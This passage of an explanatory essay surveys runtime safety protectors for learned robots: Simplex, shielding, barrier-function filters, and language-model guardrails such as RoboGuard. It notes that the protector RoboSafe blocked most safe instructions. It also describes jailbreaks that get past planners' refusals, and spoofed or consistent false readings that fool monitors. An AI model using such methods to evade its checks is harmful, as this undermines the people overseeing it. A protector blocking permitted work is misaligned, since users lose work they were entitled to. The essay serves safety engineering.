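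- Standing still is a safe state, meaning a condition in which the robot does no harm.

All of these assumptions can fail. None of them is about the learned controller, although it could learn to cross a wet floor, where the assumed braking rate no longer holds.

### Simplex

The braking protector is a very small example of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts. An untrusted, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simple, safe controller can halt the machine or steer it by well-understood methods. A monitor switches from the first controller to the second when the situation becomes dangerous.

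Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any.
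2. When the fast program finishes, the verified program goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the list is not in order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it.

The answer is right whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would still be true if a person did the fast sorting.

Machines that move are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the machine would still be in a condition the simple controller could handle after carrying out the command. If it might not be, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor allows it, even though the command may be incorrect. For the wheeled robot, the simple controller is the brake, which can handle any condition where the free space is at least as long as the stopping distance.

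Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Complex software written for that aircraft normally flies it, while a secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The newer software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The safe controller doesn't have to match the abilities of the one it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The design helps against the regress because the safe controller only has to be able to abandon the robot's job safely. If it had to finish the job, it would need to be about as capable as the robot, and so about as hard to certify.

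Sha also requires the simple controller to run on time, a condition missing from Anderson's list. A computer can make a program wait while it checks a file request, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

Engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while a machine was running. Each update to a learning robot creates the same need. More recently, engineers have also used Simplex against attacks. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker feeds old camera images to a robot arm's controller, so that the arm seems to be moving away from danger while it is really getting closer. A detector estimates the probability of an attack, and when that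 estimate stays above 0.9 for long enough, Simplex stops the arm. The robot came within 3 centimetres of a human arm in 20 of 30 runs without Simplex and in none of the 30 runs with it. In two of the runs with Simplex, the robot was stopped before the attack had started. A false alarm only causes an unnecessary stop, but a missed attack would leave the learned controller in charge. The braking rule doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on detecting that the controller has gone wrong.

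### Shielding

An engineer can work out the braking rule by hand. For more complicated situations, a computer can derive the rule from a model of the robot's surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to develop shielding for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield blocks or corrects unsafe actions and otherwise does not interfere with the learning.

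*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in a simulated grid where an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software first writes a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each one, and the probability of every outcome. It then calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability that the agent ever ends up in the lava if it takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In symbols, the risk of action *a* in state *s* is

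*r*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *r*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum runs over every state *s*′ that might come next, the minimum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and the risk is 1 in the lava. At every step of training, the shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the effect was to keep the agent a minimum distance from the lava.

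A threshold of 0.01 can still allow a high overall risk. The shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but it doesn't make the agent careful. An agent that took a hundred actions in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, would have a 63 per cent chance of disaster overall. A threshold of zero avoids this, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment with one, in which the model assumes that an adversary controls everything the agent doesn't. But if almost every action carries some risk, a threshold of zero may leave the robot with very little it can do.

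A shield also affects what the robot learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, advises that the part of the algorithm that scores actions should learn from the action the robot actually carried out. Otherwise, if the robot proposes a dangerous action and the shield substitutes a safe one, the algorithm credits the dangerous action with the good result.

Some designs use the shield only part of the time. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), engineers first verify part of the learned system and identify the states in which its actions are certain to be safe. The shield can override actions only in the other states. In experiments, the robots committed no safety violations, and the shield rarely had to override them. However, the guarantee depends on the particular network the engineers verified, so if its maker retrains it, someone has to repeat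 the verification, whereas a shield that checks every action can stay as it is.

### Control barrier functions

Braking at the last moment is crude, because it lets a robot rush at an obstacle and then stops it abruptly. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down gradually. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In the simplest version, a filter allows only commands that satisfy

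d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The quantity *h* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero, so it never drops below zero.

For a robot approaching a wall, *h* can be its distance *d* from the wall. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*d*. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away.

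When the learned controller proposes a command that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. If the command would move a robot diagonally into a wall, the filter reduces the robot's motion towards the wall without changing its motion along it. For an arm with several joints, a computer can find the closest permitted command in a few milliseconds by solving a small optimization problem.

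This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Real brakes limit how large α can be, because the robot must slow at a rate of α*v* to follow the rule *v* = α*d*. At 1.5 metres per second, an α of 1 requires the wheeled robot to slow by 1.5 metres per second every second, which its brakes can manage. Doubling α to 2 raises this to 3, which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the robot could hit the wall even though the formula appears to rule that out.

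### Fixed rules on learned robots

Engineers now put such filters on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The results let readers compare filtering a robot's commands with training it to be safe.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, tested a model called π0.5 in 900 trials. The original model violated safety constraints in 71.1 per cent of them. After further training on 19,664 safe demonstrations, it still did so in 52.6 per cent. Adding a shield to this second version, with no more training, reduced the figure to 6.1 per cent. The model proposes several actions at a time, and the shield predicts where they will take the gripper and anything it is carrying. The shield passes on only the actions before the first one predicted to come too close to an obstacle. If the first action would already come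 too close, the arm backs away a little instead. The shield sits between the model and the robot's motor controller, so it checks the movements the model proposes rather than the network that produced them.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, used a control barrier function instead. Their filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and computes an *h* that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. In 1,600 simulated trials per method, the share without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The arm also completed its task slightly more often (55.5 per cent of trials, up from 49.1), because collisions had been ruining some attempts. In one group of tasks, though, success fell from 49.5 to 39 per cent. Sometimes the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from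 touching.

In theory, a filter that covers the whole arm and has a complete map should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why theirs did not. The cameras missed some obstacles, objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator registered contact with invisible shapes slightly larger than the objects on screen. A fixed protector can ignore changes in what a robot has learned, but it must account for what the robot is holding, because a held object changes the robot's shape. When the researchers left held objects out of the filter's calculation, the collision-free share fell from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent.

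Moving obstacles are harder. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reduced the collision rate in simulation from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. A real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter's mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and a safe starting position, so Agarwal presents the reduction as an experimental result, not a guarantee. If the filter can't find any command that satisfies its conditions, it lets the original command through, which Anderson's panel would have objected to. This removes the protection in some of the situations where the robot most needs it, and stopping would usually be a better default.

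All three filters apply fixed rules but rely on learned networks to identify what the rules apply to. A robot has to touch a banana to pick it up, so the filter needs a way to tell which object is the banana. Wang and colleagues use a model that interprets images and text to determine what the robot may touch, and Agarwal uses one to name the hazard. On their real robot arm, Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the target and remove it from the map of obstacles. If the detector mistook a person's hand for the target, the software would remove the hand from the map, and the filter would then let the robot hit it.

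## What does a fixed protector fail to see?

A fixed protector has only the measurements and numbers that its designers gave it. The braking rule uses the free space ahead of the robot and assumes that the brakes slow the robot at a certain rate. An assumption like that can become false as a robot learns, even if no part breaks and nobody attacks the robot.

### Outdated assumptions

Suppose the wheeled robot learns to carry heavier loads, and its brakes now slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, half the rate the rule assumes. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the distance it needs to stop is

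0.15 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.28 metres.

The protector still brakes at 0.71 metres. The robot covers 0.15 metres before the brakes act, slows down over the remaining 0.56 metres, and hits the obstacle at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.56) = 1.06 metres per second.

The crash is worse than it would be for an unloaded robot at that speed. The load has doubled the robot's total weight, so if the brakes push as hard as before, the robot slows down at half the rate. It then hits the obstacle with as much energy as the unloaded robot would at full speed without braking.

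A fixed rule could prevent this, so the protector doesn't need to learn anything. Its designers could assume the heaviest possible load and always brake at 1.28 metres, or they could fit a scale and have the rule look up the braking rate for the measured weight. But someone has to realise that weight matters, and the robot may learn to lift more long after the designers have finished.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists the assumptions, including those about units, that different kinds of update put at risk. Many learned controllers output scaled numbers, which other software converts into movements. If an update changes the scaling, a limit of 0.5 that used to mean 10 centimetres per second might then mean 20. A limit in metres per second, applied at the motors, avoids this problem.

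The review recommends recording which versions of the robot's components each safety check covered, and treating the check as out of date when one of them changes. If a robot learns every night, every check could expire every morning, so the record also has to show what each safeguard depends on. The braking rule depends on the load, the tyres and the top speed, but not on the controller. Most updates therefore wouldn't require a new check of the braking rule, but an update that teaches the robot to lift heavier loads would.

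An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how improvement can expose a hazard that nobody had written down. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language model control the arm as it rearranged objects on a table. After each round of practice, software rewrote part of the model's instructions but left the model unchanged. The software kept a rewrite only if it increased the number of successful validation runs by at least three without increasing the number in which the arm touched the table. The model could make only 14 requests per task. On kinds of task it had not practised, it succeeded in 42 of 99 runs with the original instructions and in 60 to 84 with the improved ones.

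Across the tests on unpractised tasks, the gripper touched the table in seven runs, all with improved instructions. Yang and Xu replayed these runs and found that the rear of the right finger made contact every time. When the gripper points straight down, this part sits 12 millimetres below the tip, but the arm's tools report only the tip's position. In six runs, the model lowered the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left the rear of the finger a fraction of a millimetre clear until the gripper closed and the finger touched. In the seventh, the gripper was tilted 8.5 degrees, and the finger touched while the tip was still 20 millimetres above the table.

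The model could not have learned the right clearance from its tools, because none of them reported where the rear of the finger was. The software let the model add a fact to its instructions only if the fact cited a tool's reading. The validation runs caught some unsafe rewrites, but each candidate had only 72 runs. Instructions that cause a contact in 1 per cent of runs have about an even chance of completing 72 runs without one.

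Yang and Xu recommend a fixed clearance rule in the software that moves the arm, where the model can't change it. The remedy for this blind spot is therefore a better fixed protector. The rule would have to account for the whole gripper's shape, because a minimum tip height of 15 millimetres would have prevented six of the contacts but not the one with the tilted gripper. However, the experiment doesn't show that the improved instructions were more dangerous for the same amount of work. With the original instructions, the arm ran out of requests more often, so it made fewer of the movements that could cause a contact.

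### The same movement with a different meaning

Better measurements of the robot's body don't help when the danger depends on what a movement is for. A robot may swing a hammer at a nail while a person steadies the board, or at the person's hand. The hammer's speed and its distance from the hand can be almost the same in both cases until the last few centimetres. A rule that keeps hammers half a metre away from people prevents the attack, but it also prevents the robot from helping with the nail or handing anyone a hammer. Sheckley's watchbirds had the same problem with surgery, where a surgeon has to cut a person open to treat them.

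The robot doesn't need to be used as a weapon for a distance rule to fail. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A rule that keeps the arm away from the pitcher permits the movement that drags it off the table. They propose two tests for any protection:

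- **Validity:** do the limits now in force still express what people want protected, given the present situation and what has happened before?
- **Viability:** does the robot still have a way to stay within those limits?

Braking at 0.71 metres no longer guarantees that the overloaded robot won't hit anything, so the protection isn't valid. If someone corrects the rule while the robot is driving at full speed one metre from a wall, the protection becomes valid but isn't viable, because the robot needs 1.28 metres to stop.

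Fixed protectors have more trouble with validity. Tsai and colleagues cite tests of CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out where a robot should not go and then enforces the boundary. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures all came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern fits how these systems work. Enforcing a boundary is a calculation about motion, but there is no formula for where the boundary should be in an unfamiliar kitchen.

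Some of the missing context is what happened earlier. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. Schneider's kind of monitor could handle part of this by using one bit of memory to block the use of a dirty cloth, but it's hard to know when to clear that bit. Neither a command to rinse the cloth nor a task record that lists it as cleaned shows that it is clean. The protector needs evidence about that particular cloth, and a folded dark cloth looks much the same with or without paint. Tsai and colleagues would keep the restriction until the robot has checked the cloth or an authorised person changes the rule.

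Viability depends more on physics, but a fixed rule can misjudge it too. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its software didn't account for the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software did account for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. These figures come from a single trajectory of an arm fixed in place, so they don't show how much extra room a moving robot would need. But a gentler stop generally takes longer, so the protector has to start it earlier, which requires information about what the robot is carrying.

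Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they assume that the rest of the robot can't bypass the protector. Their proposals are a research agenda, and nobody has shown that any protector passes both tests in an ordinary home.

### False readings

A protector with the right rule can still fail if its readings are false. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out how many false readings a monitor can tolerate. The paper is about mobile phone networks, where a learned program might balance the load between radio cells. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified program when a cell comes too close to overload. Some of the monitor's readings come from customers' phones, which an attacker can buy cheaply. Others come from counters inside the base stations, which phones can't falsify.

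If an attacker can falsify *q* readings, the monitor must be able to determine whether the network is safe even after discarding any 2*q* of the readings. For example, suppose a robot has two distance sensors, one controlled by an attacker, and they read 3 metres and 0.5 metres. The protector cannot tell which reading is false. Adding a third, honest sensor lets it identify the false reading, because the two honest sensors agree. Tolerating one false sensor therefore takes three sensors, and tolerating *q* takes 2*q* + 1.

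Al-Eryani proves this assuming that readings have no noise and that the monitor leaves the learned program in control until the network is actually close to overload. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

No monitor can protect a network if the attacker can falsify every reading, because the attacker can supply the readings a safe network would produce and the monitor will respond as if the network were safe. Al-Eryani demonstrated a version of this with five programs that reported on the network and a monitor that scored each one by how well its reports agreed with the others'. False measurements drove the network to about 35 times its overload limit, while no program's score fell below 0.48. When one program instead gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The false measurements were consistent, so they caused little disagreement for the monitor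 to detect.

Readings that the attacker can't reach can greatly increase the number of false readings a monitor can tolerate. In a simulated ring of six cells with two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate only one false reading. With three, it could tolerate false readings from all six phone channels at once, because the three counters alone were enough to determine the state of the network.

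The argument about false readings also applies to robots, but these numbers don't, because they come from linear equations for one small network, and a robot has different sensors and moves in more complicated ways. If an attacker can feed a braking protector the distance readings of an empty corridor, the protector will let the robot drive into a wall at full speed. A learning protector with the same readings would have no more information, so keeping the protector fixed doesn't cause this weakness.

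A robot's trusted readings have to include the quantity that the rule uses. Sensors in the wheels are hard to falsify from outside, but they measure the robot's speed, not its distance from the wall. A bumper switch detects the wall, but too late when the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second. The braking protector therefore needs at least one distance sensor that the attacker can't deceive. Encrypting or signing the sensor's messages isn't enough, because a signature proves only where a reading came from. A laser sensor pointed at a mirror can send a correctly signed reading that is wrong.

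An attacker can also leave the readings alone and change the system's environment. Al-Eryani simulated phones that created real extra traffic in one cell. The monitor received accurate readings and correctly switched to the verified program, which handled 2 extra sessions per period but not 5. Similarly, someone could pour oil on the floor so that the wheeled robot slides into the wall even though its protector brakes in time.

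When the readings are ambiguous, a cautious monitor can consider every network state that would explain them, and switch to the verified program if any is too close to overload. In one simulated attack, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the load reached 53 times the limit. The cautious monitor switched at step 13, and the load peaked at 58 per cent of the limit. However, an attacker can force a cautious monitor to switch at any time. If a robot's protector responds by stopping it, the attacker can therefore stop the robot remotely, which is merely a nuisance as long as the robot is safe when it stops.

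### Robots with no safe stop

Cutting the power may not make a robot safe if it has to balance. A wheeled robot can have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails, so it stands still even when nothing else works. A two-legged robot needs power and working software to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts its power could make it fall on someone. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot with limp joints would fold up and probably land more softly.

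Safety standards for these machines are still in preparation. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1* invited British comments on the original proposal until April 2025. By June 2026 the document was a committee draft, which national standards bodies must still approve by vote before publication. A German and European project to adopt the standard began in March 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. ISO's separate draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots explicitly excludes balancing robots.

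The research has gaps as well. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. The review also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

Until a standard settles the matter, engineers have to choose a substitute for cutting the power. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the right response. For a humanoid, one such state is sitting down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes Digit 5, which Agility Robotics launched in September 2026. The robot detects people with cameras and other sensors and responds by moving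 out of the way, stopping or sitting down.

A seated humanoid can't fall far, but sitting down takes a controlled movement. The battery, leg motors and balance software all have to keep working until the robot is seated, and it may be carrying a load (Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds). All three belong to the trusted base, whereas a wheeled robot may need little more than a spring and a brake. In the Simplex architecture, the safe controller only has to abandon the job safely, but for a humanoid this includes not falling over. If the balance software is a trained neural network, the safe controller is itself a learned system, and the regress can start again.

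### Harm missed and work blocked

Designers can usually make a fixed protector miss less harm by making it block more work. For example, they can have it brake for the heaviest possible load, keep the hammer further from people, or make the robot sit down whenever someone walks past. The rarer the danger, the larger the share of needless interruptions. Suppose one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and a rule blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous movements and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million movements, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of its interruptions are needless, and the people who work with the robot may be tempted to switch the protector off.

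The same trade-off arises when a protector decides which updates a robot may install. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulation of a robot that learns to push objects. A gate that demanded strong evidence of improvement accepted none of the proposed updates. A less demanding gate accepted 31.6 per cent when it could use 2,000 test runs at each stage. In separate runs, the robot learned best when it installed every update without a gate. But the simulation measured how well the robot did its task, so it doesn't show how many of the extra updates would have made a real robot more dangerous.

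A robot that never moves will never hit anyone, so a protector's safety record means little without a record of the work it prevented. Tsai and colleagues recommend measuring useful progress alongside harm, and distinguishing cases where the robot safely gives up a task it can't do from cases where it refuses one it could have done safely.

Extra information can reduce both kinds of error. If the wheeled robot has a scale to weigh its load, it can brake early when the load is heavy and late when it isn't.

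Designers can also narrow the robot's task so that the protector needs less information. If the wheeled robot's top speed were 1 metre per second, it could stop within 0.6 metres even with the heavier load, and the original 0.71-metre rule would be safe again. ISO's draft for balancing robots also narrows the task. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and it leaves out robots that people ride, extreme climates, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. Each exclusion removes a hazard that a fixed rule would otherwise have to cover.

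The limits have to stay in place as the robot learns, so something the robot can't change must enforce them, such as a fence or a scale that locks the wheels when the load is too heavy. However, narrow limits defeat much of the purpose of a general household robot, which people would buy to handle new objects and tasks. Homes also contain children, pets and lamp cords, and nobody can fence all of them off. Designers of household robots therefore have the strongest reason to want a protector that can interpret a scene, perhaps with the help of a language model.

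## Does a protector that uses a language model restart the regress?

A household robot could hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it, and no speed limit or braking distance would prevent this. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* to argue that nobody can list every such hazard in advance. They suggest that a robot with broad abilities may need a protector with an equally broad understanding of safety, a "safety generalist". This is very close to the regress argument's premise that an adequate protector must learn. The obvious candidate is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, because it already contains a good deal of everyday knowledge about things like food and babies.

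A protector that uses a language model restarts the regress, because nobody can prove that the model's judgements are right. But designers can choose how much depends on those judgements. In the RoboGuard system, for example, a language model writes the rules and a fixed program enforces them.

### How RoboGuard works

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that checks a language model's plans for a robot before the robot carries them out. A user types a request, and the language model, acting as planner, replies with a list of steps, such as going to a room and inspecting an object. Planners usually refuse harmful requests, but some users find wording that gets past the refusal, a technique called jailbreaking.

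The designer first gives RoboGuard a description of what the robot can do and a few general rules. In the experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot is running, RoboGuard works in two stages:

1. A language model receives the rules, the description and the robot's world model, which is a stored description of its surroundings built from its sensors. Here the world model is a text file that lists places, the routes between them and the objects in each. The language model goes through the rules one by one and writes constraints that apply them to this particular building.
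2. A fixed algorithm compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan satisfies all of them, the algorithm passes it on. Otherwise it discards the plan and substitutes behaviour that does satisfy them.

The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's message. Jailbreaks work through the wording of that message, so they can compromise the planner but cannot directly reach the protector. The planner's output goes only to the fixed algorithm, which cannot be jailbroken through wording.

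The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Suppose the world model shows a person in region 2. The language model might write

G ¬goto(region_2).

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. The algorithm turns this rule into a machine with two states, "kept" and "broken". The machine starts in "kept" and reads the plan one step at a time. If it reads goto(region_2), it switches to "broken" and stays there. A plan to visit region 1 and then region 2 ends in "broken", so the algorithm rejects it. Schneider's one-bit monitor works similarly, except that RoboGuard reads the whole plan before the robot moves.

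RoboGuard rewrites the constraints as the world model changes. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The world model contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always obeys the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. As with the braking rule, the guarantee holds even if the robot's maker retrains or replaces the planner.

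The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraints are right. If the language model overlooks the person in region 2, the algorithm approves a plan to drive into them, and the theorem is still true. As Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge, safety depends on whether the constraints match what the designer would consider safe in that situation.

Even a sensible constraint may not rule out what it seems to rule out. If the only route to region 1 runs through region 2, the command goto(region_1) satisfies the rule above but takes the robot past the person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that checking a formula exactly doesn't ensure that its terms correspond to the right things in the world. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) adds that such guarantees depend on the interface, which here means that each command must do what its description says.

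### The test results

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours: looking for the most harmful place to detonate a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, fetching a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a forbidden area, spying on someone, and driving into someone. They worded each request in ten ways and tried it in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each type of attack succeeded.

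| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Standard jailbreak | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Jailbreak tailored to the planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Tailored to the protected robot, from its inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5 |
| The same, with a view of the world model | not applicable | 2.9 |
| The same, with a view of the constraints | not applicable | 3.8 |
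| The same, with a view of both | not applicable | 5.2 |

RoboGuard didn't get in the way of harmless work in these tests, since the robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without it.

Keeping the user's message away from the protector seems to work well. Even an attacker who could see the protector's internal state and the world model succeeded in only 5.2 per cent of trials. However, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

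The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot with 35 harmful requests. Tailored jailbreaks always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it. They think the result was better than in simulation because they could make the simulated scenes harder. The sample was also small, and zero failures in 35 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 8 per cent.

### What remains of the regress

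Since the algorithm enforces the constraints correctly, RoboGuard's failures come from constraints that are missing or wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues found that some of these failures involved complicated sequences of events, and others involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer. Isolating the protector probably makes the hammer harder to judge, because the language model has only the rules and the map, and no information about why the user wants the hammer.

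RoboGuard's safety also depends on how the language model reaches its answer. In the office-building tests, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8 per cent when it wrote them straight away. Making the model's output more random raised the second figure to 25.7 per cent but did not change the first. The general rules, the algorithm and the theorem were the same throughout. The theorem would therefore still hold if a designer changed the prompt in a way that made attacks several times more likely to succeed.

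RoboGuard's trusted base contains the fixed algorithm, the language model and the world model. Engineers can prove the algorithm correct but have no such proof for the other two. If the robot's sensors miss a person, nothing in the language model's input would prompt it to write a constraint about that person. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly corrupted world model would need safeguards for the robot's perception. Those safeguards would be another protector, and if they used learned image recognition, they would need protection too.

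The damage from a missing constraint depends on how the planner behaves without it. The formula for chains of protectors represents this behaviour as *b*, the probability that a machine behaves properly when its protector has failed. In tests without RoboGuard, which give a rough idea of *b*, the planner avoided harm in 98.7 per cent of trials with plain requests but in only 7.7 per cent with tailored jailbreaks. A missing constraint is therefore unlikely to harm an ordinary user, but an attacker can usually exploit it.

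Even 98.7 per cent may be too optimistic, because the planner and the protector both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o misses a danger when planning, it may also miss it when writing the constraints. RoboGuard works with other planners, so a designer could use a different model for each role. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in the constraints than GPT-4o, but nothing in RoboGuard would check for the mistakes that remained.

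### A less favourable test

RoboGuard did considerably worse in an outside comparison. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six protectors in simulated homes, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, with hazards including fire, electric shock and poisoning. The harm happened in 47.7 per cent of runs without a protector and 23.9 per cent with RoboGuard, averaged over five types of attack. One likely reason is that household hazards often depend on what a robot does with an object, while several of the behaviours in RoboGuard's own tests depended on where the robot went.

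The same study reports that RoboGuard intervened in 18 per cent of the unsafe runs, but the share of harmful runs fell by 24 percentage points. Those interventions could account for a fall of at most 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit the result to RoboGuard's ability to send a rejected plan back to the planner for another try, so their count of interventions probably leaves out some of the cases in which it did this.

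The protector RoboSafe uses a language model to write safety conditions and checks every action against them. It seemed to be the safest protector, with harm in only 5.8 per cent of runs, but this was because it blocked most instructions, whether safe or not. It intervened in about 93 per cent of the unsafe runs and blocked 91 per cent of the safe instructions, so blocking nine instructions in ten at random would have prevented about as much harm. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 64.8 to 11.3 per cent.

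AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules and no language model, had the opposite problem. It blocked only 3.4 per cent of safe instructions, and the robot completed almost as many safe tasks as without a protector, but harm still happened in 35.6 per cent of unsafe runs. These results support using learned protectors in homes, since the fixed rules in this test missed most of the danger, but they also show that a learned protector can easily make a robot useless.

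More information didn't always help the learned protectors. When Wang and colleagues gave two of them the robot's camera image as well as text, both missed more attacks. One of them, Llama Guard 3 Vision, missed 44.4 per cent of attacks when it checked plans from text alone and 66.1 per cent with the image. It also blocked fewer safe instructions. The researchers suggest that the ordinary household objects in the image made the warning signs in the text harder to detect. A scale improves the braking rule because an engineer decides exactly how the rule uses the weight, whereas nobody directly decides how a neural network uses an image.

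Learned protectors are slow, too. RoboGuard's own processing averaged 7.6 seconds per task, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel more than 11 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable for checking a plan before the robot sets off, but the robot still needs a fast, fixed protector for its brakes.

### A learned part that can only restrict

Another way to limit the damage is to let the learned part forbid additional actions but never permit any that the fixed rules forbid. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose this as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a legal and technical system for controlling AI agents, including robots. Before each important action, fixed software checks it against machine-readable contracts and passes unclear cases to a responsible person. A learned component, which learns from that person's past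 decisions, may narrow what the agent can do or require further approval, but it can't override the fixed software or widen the agent's authority. If the person always approves a certain kind of action, the component can propose a new rule, which takes effect only if the person agrees.

Blycha and colleagues mention Juvenal's question and answer it with this restriction. If the learned component makes a mistake or colludes with the agent, it can fail to stop an action the contracts allow, but it can't authorise one they deny. Blycha and colleagues haven't tested the design yet.

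Suppose a robot is carrying a tray through a living room. A fixed rule limits it to 1.5 metres per second, the braking rule applies as usual, and the learned part may only lower the speed limit. It could go wrong in several ways:

- It mistakes a doll for a child and lowers the limit to 0.2 metres per second, so the tray arrives late.
- It mistakes a child for a doll and leaves the limit alone. The robot can still go no faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the braking rule still applies.
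- It crashes and sends nothing. The robot either stops or carries on under the fixed rules, depending on what the designer chose.
- An intruder takes control of it. The intruder can bring the robot to a halt but can't make it go faster than the fixed limit.

In each case the robot either does less work or loses some extra protection, but it stays within its fixed rules. It needs no further protector to enforce those rules against the learned part. The learned part can keep learning, and engineers can rely on the fixed limits without first certifying each new version.

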